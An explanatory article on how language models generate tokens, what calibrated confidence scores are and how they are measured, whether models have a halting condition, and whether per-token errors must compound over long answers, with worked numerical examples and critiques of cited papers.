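# Do language models have a halting condition, and can their confidence scores be trusted as probabilities?

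## How does a language model produce an answer, and what is a calibrated confidence score?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train a neural network on a vast body of writing until it can assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, in a passage. To write an answer, an essay or code, the program repeatedly uses the network to choose a token and adds it to the passage. It stops when it chooses a special end-of-sequence token, but choosing that token doesn't test whether the answer is right.

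A halting condition is a rule that ends a computation. A language model's end-of-sequence token ends its answer but doesn't certify that the answer is right. Some people conclude that every output must therefore carry an uncertainty that the model can neither remove nor detect. Whether that follows depends partly on whether the signals that come with an answer, such as a probability or a remark like "I am 80% sure", rise and fall with how often the model is right. Researchers study this as calibration. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right.

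### From a question to an answer

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace how a chat program answers the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The program first puts a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and any earlier turns of the conversation before the question. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an index number. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller, and one 12-word German sentence in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. Each index number selects an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token. The network's layers then transform these lists using weights fixed during training.

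The network's output is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. In the textbook's chapter on generation, Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the text "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. A logit of 1.2 for "all" becomes a probability of 0.44, and a logit of −0.5 for "that" becomes 0.08.

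The program must now pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest every time. It gives the same output whenever the model and the input are the same, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities has the opposite fault: the vocabulary holds a great many odd tokens, each very unlikely, and together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. The most common remedy is temperature, a number τ that divides every logit before the softmax:

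P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so "temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding. The probabilities for the four-word vocabulary are as follows.

| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
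| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Every column uses the same network and the same text. Only the temperature, which the operator sets, differs, and it changes the probability of "all" from 0.25 to 0.95. A token probability therefore means little without the temperature used to compute it.

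The program appends the chosen token and runs the network again on the longer text. In the Darwin example, "Charles" is likely to come first, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes very likely. The program never removes a token, and the network takes the model's earlier tokens as input just as it takes the user's words, so a wrong token chosen early affects everything after it.

The end-of-sequence token is in the same vocabulary as the other tokens and gets its probability from the same softmax. The opening definition in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a collection of probability distributions, one for each possible text so far, over the next symbol or the end. The probability of a complete answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, times the probability of ending after the last one.

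### Base models, post-training and reasoning models

Training sets the network's weights in several stages; Jurafsky and Martin count four. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Because this penalty measures how well the network predicts what people have written, it favors true statements only to the extent that the writing is true. Pretraining produces a base model.

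A base model continues its prompt, which does not always produce an answer. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The remaining three stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people, or other models, ranked above an alternative. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. All three stages change the next-token probabilities, so a measurement made on a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

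Heavy use of that last stage produced reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they give a final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits these models, and the wider practice of using more computation during generation, with a large jump in performance from the end of 2024 onward. Reasoning models still generate text through the loop described above, and the final answer depends on the reasoning text as well as on the question.

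### Three confidence signals

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in an answer, such as "Charles Darwin", in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes to express its confidence in the answer, usually because the prompt asked for one. Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

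An invented example shows how confidence scores for the same answer can differ. Suppose a model answers "Charles Darwin", giving "Charles" a probability of 0.92 and then "Darwin" 0.98. The product, 0.90, is the probability of that wording. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many studies use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 here. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines its token score this way. If asked how likely its answer is to be correct, the same model might write "0.99". In ten fresh runs, it might name Darwin nine times and Alfred Russel Wallace once, for an agreement of 0.9. The three confidence scores for this answer are then 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9, and none is by definition the probability that the answer is correct.

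Token probability concerns wording. A reply could as easily open with "The author was", and any probability given to "The" reduces the probability of "Charles" without reflecting doubt about Darwin. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probability is the only one of these signals that every answer has automatically. Stated confidence needs a prompt, and the "0.99" is itself a string of tokens from the same loop. The practical advantage of stated confidence is that users, and other programs that act on a model's output, see the text but not the softmax.

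Measuring answer agreement requires several runs per question. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should produce stable answers across repeated generations, but adds that consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. Agreement also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, all ten runs in principle give the same answer, so agreement is 1 for every question. Someone must also decide which answers count as the same, since "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" should count as one answer.

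The labels vary between papers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) follows an earlier survey in sorting the methods into these three families, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list behaviour such as hedging or refusing as their third kind of signal and leave out agreement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" in a different sense. It samples four answers per question (32 for problems from the AIME mathematics competition), groups equivalent answers and takes the largest group as the model's answer. The confidence score is the average stated confidence within that group, regardless of the group's size. The same paper computes "token probability" over the tokens the model uses to state its confidence, whereas Kim and Kang use the tokens of the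 answer. Two papers can therefore use the same name for different signals, and even when the signal is the same, the measuring procedure can change the result.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked on classifiers of images and documents before the present kind of language model existed. A score is perfectly calibrated if

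P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a confidence score is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be right. If only 65 are right, the score is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it is separate from calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, while a model that is right only 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 0.3. Developers mostly publish accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

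The third property, discrimination, is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. Discussions of calibration often conflate the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do so when they compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. They say the more useful model is the one whose confidence flags its errors, and they attribute the difference to calibration. But a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is calibrated by their own definition, and it can't flag errors because it has no discrimination. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point with a constant classifier, which is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores its input and always outputs the overall success rate.

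### Measuring the three properties

The definition of calibration does not translate directly into a measurement. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test may contain a single answer at exactly 0.8137, and the accuracy of one answer is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence; for a calibrated score the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

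ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confₘ is the mean confidence of all answers in the bin.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check probability forecasts of the weather, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

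Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

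AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and s⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance level. Because only the order of the scores counts, adding 0.1 to every confidence changes nothing.

If a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6, and six of each ten are right, the first group is overconfident by 0.3 and the second is exactly calibrated. ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer in the first group contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for a total of 3.30. In the second group, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a total of 2.40. Dividing the sum, 5.70, by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.285. AUROC compares each of the 12 right answers with each of the 8 wrong ones, which gives 96 pairs. The right answer has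 the higher score in 24 pairs, the wrong one does in 24, and 48 are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

A simple correction is to give all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6. Twelve of the twenty are right, so ECE falls to 0, and the Brier score falls to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5. The score is now perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone find the eight errors because it is the same for every answer. The table compares both cases with a third, in which the right answers all have a confidence of 0.55 and the wrong ones all have 0.45.

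| Confidence given to the twenty answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to ten and 0.6 to ten, six of each ten right | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 to the twelve right, 0.45 to the eight wrong | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 1 |

The third score has by far the worst ECE, but no wrong answer scores above 0.5. A reader who knew to use that threshold could avoid every error by accepting only answers above it.

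The Brier score prefers the third case because it mixes the two properties. For a group of answers that share a confidence p and have accuracy a, the mean squared difference works out as

(p − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration gap. The second does not depend on p, and it shrinks only if the confidence score sorts answers into groups where nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong. With all twenty answers at 0.6, the first term is zero, and the remaining 0.24 arises because the confidence score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The formula also shows why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A group's Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals a, so exaggerating confidence makes it worse.

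ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose ten answers have confidence 0.62 and nine are right, while another ten have confidence 0.78 and only five are right. With bins of width 0.1, the groups are separate, each is off by 0.28, and so ECE is 0.28. With bins of width 0.2, they share a bin whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is 0. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning never overstates the true calibration error and can severely understate it. The practical effect varies. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), a study of question answering, found little difference between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of answers. Kim and Kang tried other ways of estimating ECE on five open models, and the choice changed the difference between stated confidence and token probability by only 0.005 to 0.027. A low ECE is still weaker evidence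 than it looks, because binning can hide errors and a constant score can also achieve it.

### Calibration belongs to a set of answers

Every formula above covers many answers because calibration is a property of a set of answers to a set of questions. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated score of 0.9 goes with a wrong answer one time in ten. A single right answer with that score doesn't prove that the model is calibrated or miscalibrated either. One answer can prove miscalibration only when its confidence is at an extreme, such as a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1.

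Larger batches of answers give stronger evidence about calibration. If each answer scored at 0.9 had an independent 90% chance of being right, a batch of ten would contain eight or fewer right answers about 26% of the time, so eight out of ten is unremarkable. Six or fewer would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the first group in the twenty-answer example is fair evidence of overconfidence, though a careful tester would want more than ten answers.

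Calibration depends on the choice of questions as much as on their number. Suppose ten of the twenty answers with confidence 0.6 were to easy questions and ten were to hard ones, and the model got nine of the easy questions and three of the hard ones right. The score is calibrated for the twenty together, but it is 0.3 too low for the easy questions and 0.3 too high for the hard ones.

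## Does a language model have a halting condition?

### The argument from the missing stopping rule

Some programs stop because they have found the answer. To find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, Euclid's method divides 252 by 105, which leaves a remainder of 42, then 105 by 42, which leaves 21, then 42 by 21, which leaves 0. The zero ends the calculation and proves that 21 is the answer. The loop that runs a language model has no step that proves its answer is correct, and ends when the program picks the end-of-sequence token.

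Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) base an objection on this difference in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They want a predictor to abstain when the evidence for an answer falls below a stated threshold, and they argue that a language model has no natural way to do so, because "a model trained to continue text does not, by default, decline to continue". In their view, asking the model how confident it is doesn't help, since the reply is more text, and training teaches the model how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. All three have ties to the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a rival class of models, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their premises about how a language model works are easy to check independently.

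A second argument comes from the theory of computation. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) claim that no procedure can determine in advance whether a language model will stop. They conclude that the model can't predict or check its output beforehand, so it can generate anything, including falsehoods.

These points make a stronger case together. If neither the ending nor the model's stated confidence shows that an answer is right, and the model can't predict its own output, then every output seems to have some uncertainty that the model can't detect or remove.

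"Halting condition" can mean a rule that ends the text, a rule that certifies the answer, or a guarantee in advance that the program will stop. Euclid's method provides all three, since the remainders get smaller at every step and must reach zero. A language model might provide one without the others.

### Ending the text

The end-of-sequence token is a halting condition that the model learns. Training texts end with this token, so training penalizes the model for mispredicting it, as it does for any word. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives the example of two training texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model that fits this pair well gives the end token a probability of about 0.5 after "boy", close to 0 after the comma, and close to 1 after the final full stop.

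Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, derive what this number means in general:

P(end | text so far) = P(the whole text is x | the text begins with x)

where x is the text so far. The end token's probability is thus the model's estimate that a text which begins this way is already complete.

A language model can have a rule for ending its text and still run forever. Du and colleagues call a model tight if its text ends with probability 1, and they give an example that isn't tight. It writes only the letters a and b, starting with a. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2, and ends with probability 0.1. After a b, it always writes another b. The text ends only if the end token comes before the first b, which has probability 1/3, so the text runs forever with probability 2/3.

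Giving the end token some probability at every step doesn't guarantee that a text ends either. In another of their examples, that probability starts at 0.5 and then falls to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on, shrinking so fast that about 30% of texts never end. If it falls more slowly, through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of still running after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero, so the model is tight. Tightness depends on whether the stopping probabilities add up to infinity.

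Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. (The transformer is the network design behind most current language models.) The vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings that enter the network lie within fixed limits. The layers are continuous functions, and the operation that mixes information between tokens takes weighted averages, so the numbers that come out also lie within fixed limits, however long the text is. The logits are therefore bounded, and the softmax of bounded logits can't fall below some positive number ε. If the end token has a probability of at least ε at every step, then

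P(the text runs past n tokens) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the probability of stopping is at least ε = 0.001 at every step, the probability that the model is still generating is at most 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000. The average length is at most 1/ε, or 1,000 tokens.

The theorem doesn't give a value for ε, which can be very small. If every logit lies between −B and B and the vocabulary has V tokens, the softmax formula gives ε ≥ exp(−2B)/V. With B = 10 and V = 100,000, that is about 2 in 100 trillion, which limits the average length only to about 50 trillion tokens. Models stop at sensible places because training raises the end token's probability where texts tend to end. The theorem rules out text that never ends only if the model uses the softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, and the program draws tokens from the full distribution. Any temperature τ above zero satisfies the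 second condition, because dividing bounded logits by τ leaves them bounded.

### Decoding rules that can miss the end token

Many programs choose from only part of the distribution. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the end token is never among the tokens considered, the program can't pick it, even if the model gives it a nonzero probability at every step.

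Suppose we change the two-letter model so that after each b it writes another b with probability 0.9 and ends with probability 0.1. The chance of ending is now 0.1 at every step, so ordinary sampling always finishes, after ten letters on average. Greedy decoding never finishes, because after each a the most likely token is another a. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6 also never finishes, because a alone, at 0.7, exceeds the threshold and the program discards every other token.

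Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that whether a model halts can depend on the decoding rule. They build a network in which the end token always ranks last. Ordinary sampling from this network ends with probability 1, but any decoding rule that excludes even the lowest-ranked token runs forever.

They then looked for the problem in two kinds of recurrent network that they trained on Wikipedia text. Recurrent networks are an older design that passes a running summary from one token to the next. Each network had to continue ten-token openings, and the researchers counted a continuation as unfinished if it reached 1,500 tokens without ending, which is more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. These are the average shares of unfinished continuations over ten training runs.

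| Decoding rule | Simple recurrent network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

The pattern fits the proof, since the rules that consider fewer tokens mostly leave more text unfinished. GPT-2, an early transformer, did much worse. Welleck and colleagues trained its 117-million-weight version further on Wikipedia text, and under greedy decoding 37.91% of its continuations had not ended by 500 tokens. That limit is much lower than 1,500, so some of these texts might have ended later. GPT-2 also had none of the post-training that current assistants get, so its figure is weak evidence of how often they fail to stop.

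The unfinished texts were often loops. One LSTM continuation repeated the phrase "The One" until the limit. Loops arise because the network takes its own earlier output as input, so producing a phrase can make it more likely to appear again. Welleck and colleagues' proof uses a network in which a token's logit rises once the token has been used. Greedy decoding then leaves the loop only if a different token becomes the most likely. Ordinary sampling eventually leaves the loop because it has some chance of picking a different token at each step.

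One remedy is to add the end token to the group that top-k or nucleus sampling considers, whatever its rank. Its chance is then at least as high as in the model, and the guarantee returns. That doesn't help greedy decoding, so Welleck and colleagues also designed a self-terminating model, in which the end token's probability after t tokens is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

where ε is now a number the designer sets. Once this exceeds 0.5, no other token can be likelier, and greedy decoding has to stop. For GPT-2 they used ε = 0.0025, which crosses 0.5 after about 277 tokens, so the share of texts unfinished at 500 tokens had to be zero, and it was. The price was worse prediction. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

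Choi and colleagues attribute part of that drawback to a design in which the end token's probability can only rise. In their example, the probability has to fall after "I am a boy" if a comma follows. Their version keeps a rising floor of the same form but lets the probability rise and fall above it. They prove that it still always ends, and they report better perplexity than the original self-terminating model. Both designs guarantee an ending by counting tokens, so the floor rises at the same rate whether the answer is right or wrong.

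Deployed systems also have stopping rules outside the model. The program that runs the network can cut the text off at a token limit. An operator can also choose a stop string, a sequence of characters that makes the program end the output as soon as it appears. Neither rule changes the network's weights or probabilities. A token limit ends generation even if the model is stuck in a loop, though the answer may break off mid-sentence. The claim that language models have no halting condition is therefore false if it means that nothing ends the text.

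### Predicting whether a model will stop

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will halt, then does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and halt if it was "loops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

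Banerjee and colleagues give two arguments that no procedure can decide whether any given language model halts. The first applies Turing's result to language models because they are programs. That isn't enough, because a problem that is unsolvable for programs in general can be easy for a particular kind. Programs without loops, for instance, always halt. Banerjee and colleagues anticipate this objection and offer a second argument, in which a language model simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof. A procedure that could decide whether any language model halts would then also decide whether the Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

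This proof works only if a language model can simulate every Turing machine, and a Turing machine has an unlimited tape to write on. For that premise, Banerjee and colleagues cite Schuurmans's *Memory Augmented Large Language Models Are Computationally Universal*, which concerns models with added memory that a language model lacks on its own. The claim has still spread. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucination (false or unfounded output), Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat undecidable halting as proven. They infer that a model can't determine in advance when to stop, and they list this among the causes of logical errors.

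A language model without added memory has a finite window of L tokens, the longest text its network can take as input. If the model is fixed and runs at temperature zero with a fixed rule for ties, its next token depends only on the text in the window. If the program running the model stops when the window is full, the output ends within L tokens, so generation always halts.

Suppose instead that the program drops the oldest token to make room and carries on. The window can hold only

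V + V² + … + Vᴸ

different non-empty texts. A run that lasts longer than this must have had the same text in its window twice. The same window always leads to the same next token, so everything between the two occurrences repeats forever. Every run therefore either stops or goes into a cycle, and another program can find out which by running the model and comparing each window with all the earlier ones. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible windows, so the answer is known by the fifteenth.

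For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible windows is roughly a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros, so in the worst case this method would take too long to be practical. Halting is still decidable for such a model, because the method would always give the right answer with unlimited time and memory, which is all that decidability requires.

Halting remains decidable under random sampling. Du and colleagues prove that a model with finitely many states ends with probability 1 exactly when every state it can reach has some route to an ending. The first version of the two-letter model fails this test because it can reach b, which has no route to an ending. When a program samples from the full softmax, the end token has some probability in every window, so the model always passes. For top-k or nucleus sampling, a program could in principle check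 the windows one by one. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that hardware, batching and numerical libraries can make the output vary even at temperature zero. The same reasoning covers this variation, which can be treated as another source of chance.

Banerjee and colleagues also claim that, because halting is undecidable, the probability of endless output is above zero. The tightness theorem proves that this probability is exactly zero for a transformer under ordinary sampling, even with no limit on the context window.

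The undecidability claim is more plausible for a program that lets a model store text outside its window and read it back. If the store has no limit, the whole system may be able to simulate any Turing machine, and Turing's result would then apply to it. The result may also apply to an idealised transformer with an unlimited window and exact arithmetic under greedy decoding. Real computers have neither unlimited storage nor exact arithmetic. In practice, though, the quickest way to learn how long an answer will be is often to generate it.

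Even if halting were undecidable, the conclusion about false answers wouldn't follow. A program can search for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation by trying one set of numbers after another and printing the first that works. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no general method can tell, for every such equation, whether a solution exists, so no general method can tell whether this search will stop. Yet any answer the program prints is correct. Predictable halting doesn't make answers correct either. It is easy to predict when a program that answers "Paris" to every question will stop, but most of its answers are wrong.

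A model, a person or another program can check an answer after the model has written it, without having predicted it. The argument by Banerjee and colleagues fails because it assumes the answer must be known beforehand. Whether some errors are inevitable for other reasons depends on theorems about learning, not on when a program stops.

### Certifying the answer

The objection is stronger when it concerns certification. Suppose a model answers the question about *The Origin of Species* with "Charles Darwin" in one run and "Alfred Russel Wallace" in another. Both are complete answers, so the end token could have a probability of 0.9 after each. The loop doesn't compare either name with a source or test the evidence for it against a threshold. Vandeventer and colleagues are right that the architecture includes no such check by default.

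Developers can still add a halting condition. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, so training can raise its probability on questions the model tends to get wrong. A program around the model can withhold any answer whose confidence score is too low, which is the kind of abstention that Vandeventer and colleagues ask for. For some tasks, a verifier such as a proof checker can show that the work is finished, as a zero remainder does in Euclid's method, and reinforcement learning can reward a reasoning model for stopping at a good point. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that calibration added from outside is not a property of the model itself. That is a fair point about the architecture, but users need the whole system to be reliable, wherever the check is.

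The lack of a certificate also doesn't make errors undetectable. A weather model stops after computing the last hour of its forecast, which doesn't certify the forecast, but forecasters can still check how well its rain probabilities are calibrated. Similarly, a language model's stated confidence may track accuracy closely or poorly, even though it is generated text. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that a model's assessment of its own answers can be informative on familiar kinds of questions, though it gets worse on unfamiliar ones. An informative score detects some errors, even if it misses others, so their evidence doesn't support the claim that a model's uncertainty is undetectable.

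## Can the uncertainty in an output be reduced to zero?

Whether the uncertainty in an answer can be reduced to zero depends on its source. It can come from the random sampling of tokens, ambiguity in the question, or gaps in what the model has learned.

### Randomness, ambiguity and ignorance

Output probabilities alone don't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question or from ignorance. Suppose a model is asked many times for the capital of Georgia and answers Tbilisi in half of the runs and Atlanta in the other half. Both answers may be correct, since the question could mean the country or the American state. If the model splits evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, the split reflects ignorance, because that question is clear. In both cases each city has a probability of 0.5, and a random draw decides which one appears in a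 given run.

Researchers often call uncertainty from chance or ambiguity aleatoric, and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. Setting the temperature to zero removes chance from the choice of each token. If a question about Georgia could mean the country or the state, the model can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one the user means or by answering for both. Only new information, such as more training data or a document in the prompt, reduces ignorance.

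A question with no yes-or-no answer can still have a correct answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it, so a model that gives this as its answer is correct.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove errors

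The softmax seems to support the idea that uncertainty never reaches zero, since it gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. If a rival's logit is lower than the favorite's by a gap g, then at temperature τ

P(rival) / P(favorite) = exp(−g/τ)

At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 10 below the top token's has about 0.005% of the top token's probability. That share falls to about 2 parts in a billion at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 0.7% at a temperature of 2.

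In exact arithmetic, the total probability of every token except the most likely one is never zero, but it can be as small as we like. It depends on the gap in logits and on the number of tokens, since many tiny probabilities can add up. If 100,000 other tokens each have a logit 10 below that of the most likely token, together they have about 4.5 times its probability, and it comes up only 18% of the time. With a gap of 20, together they have about 0.0002 times its probability. On a real computer the total can be zero, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to zero once the gap passes about 104.

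This leftover probability is the chance that the program draws some other token, not the chance that the favorite is wrong. If the training text repeatedly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model asked for the capital could give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99999, leaving almost nothing for the right answer, Canberra.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model still errs when it gives a wrong answer the highest probability. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each of ten questions and always gives one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The likelier answer is right on eight questions and wrong on two. At a temperature of 1, the model is right on average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. At temperature zero, it is right 80% of the time, but it gets the same two questions wrong in every run, whereas at a temperature of 1 it gets each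 of them right 30% of the time.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists sampling randomness as only one cause of false output, alongside others such as misinformation and outdated facts in the training data.

### Do errors compound?

Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

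P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, and a 1,000-token answer with probability 0.00004. LeCun concludes that models that write one token at a time are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had a stake in this conclusion, because he was then chief AI scientist at Meta and the lecture recommends a rival design that he developed. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

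The formula implies a half-life of roughly 0.69/e tokens, the length at which half of the answers are right. This is 69 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 690 for 0.1%. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length of text the model can write with the same reliability.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

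Letting the error rate vary between tokens makes little difference by itself. Suppose a 100-token answer contains five tokens that carry the facts, each with an error rate of 2%, and 95 easy tokens, each with an error rate of 0.01%. The answer is right with probability 0.90, almost the same as if every token had the average rate. The two assumptions give different results when the answer gets longer without containing more facts. With the same five factual tokens and 995 easy ones, the probability is 0.82. Applying the shorter answer's average rate to all 1,000 tokens would give 0.33, because the error rates would add up faster as the text grows.

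The independence assumption matters more. Suppose the model misreads one question in ten and gets each token of that answer wrong with probability 0.1, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its answers contain no errors, whether they are 100 tokens long or 1,000. LeCun's formula spreads the same errors evenly across answers, so nearly every long answer contains at least one. He partly conceded the point in a 2024 interview, calling independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

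To model recovery, Miranda proposes a process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model that is on track goes off with probability e at each token, and a model that is off track gets back on with probability r. If it starts on track, then after n tokens

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. When r is positive, the last term decays and the probability levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table applies these alternatives to an error rate of 1%.

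| Assumption about errors | Right after 100 tokens | Right after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and permanent | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Permanent, but all in a tenth of the answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Independent, 1% chance of recovery per token | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Independent, 10% chance of recovery per token | 0.91 | 0.91 |

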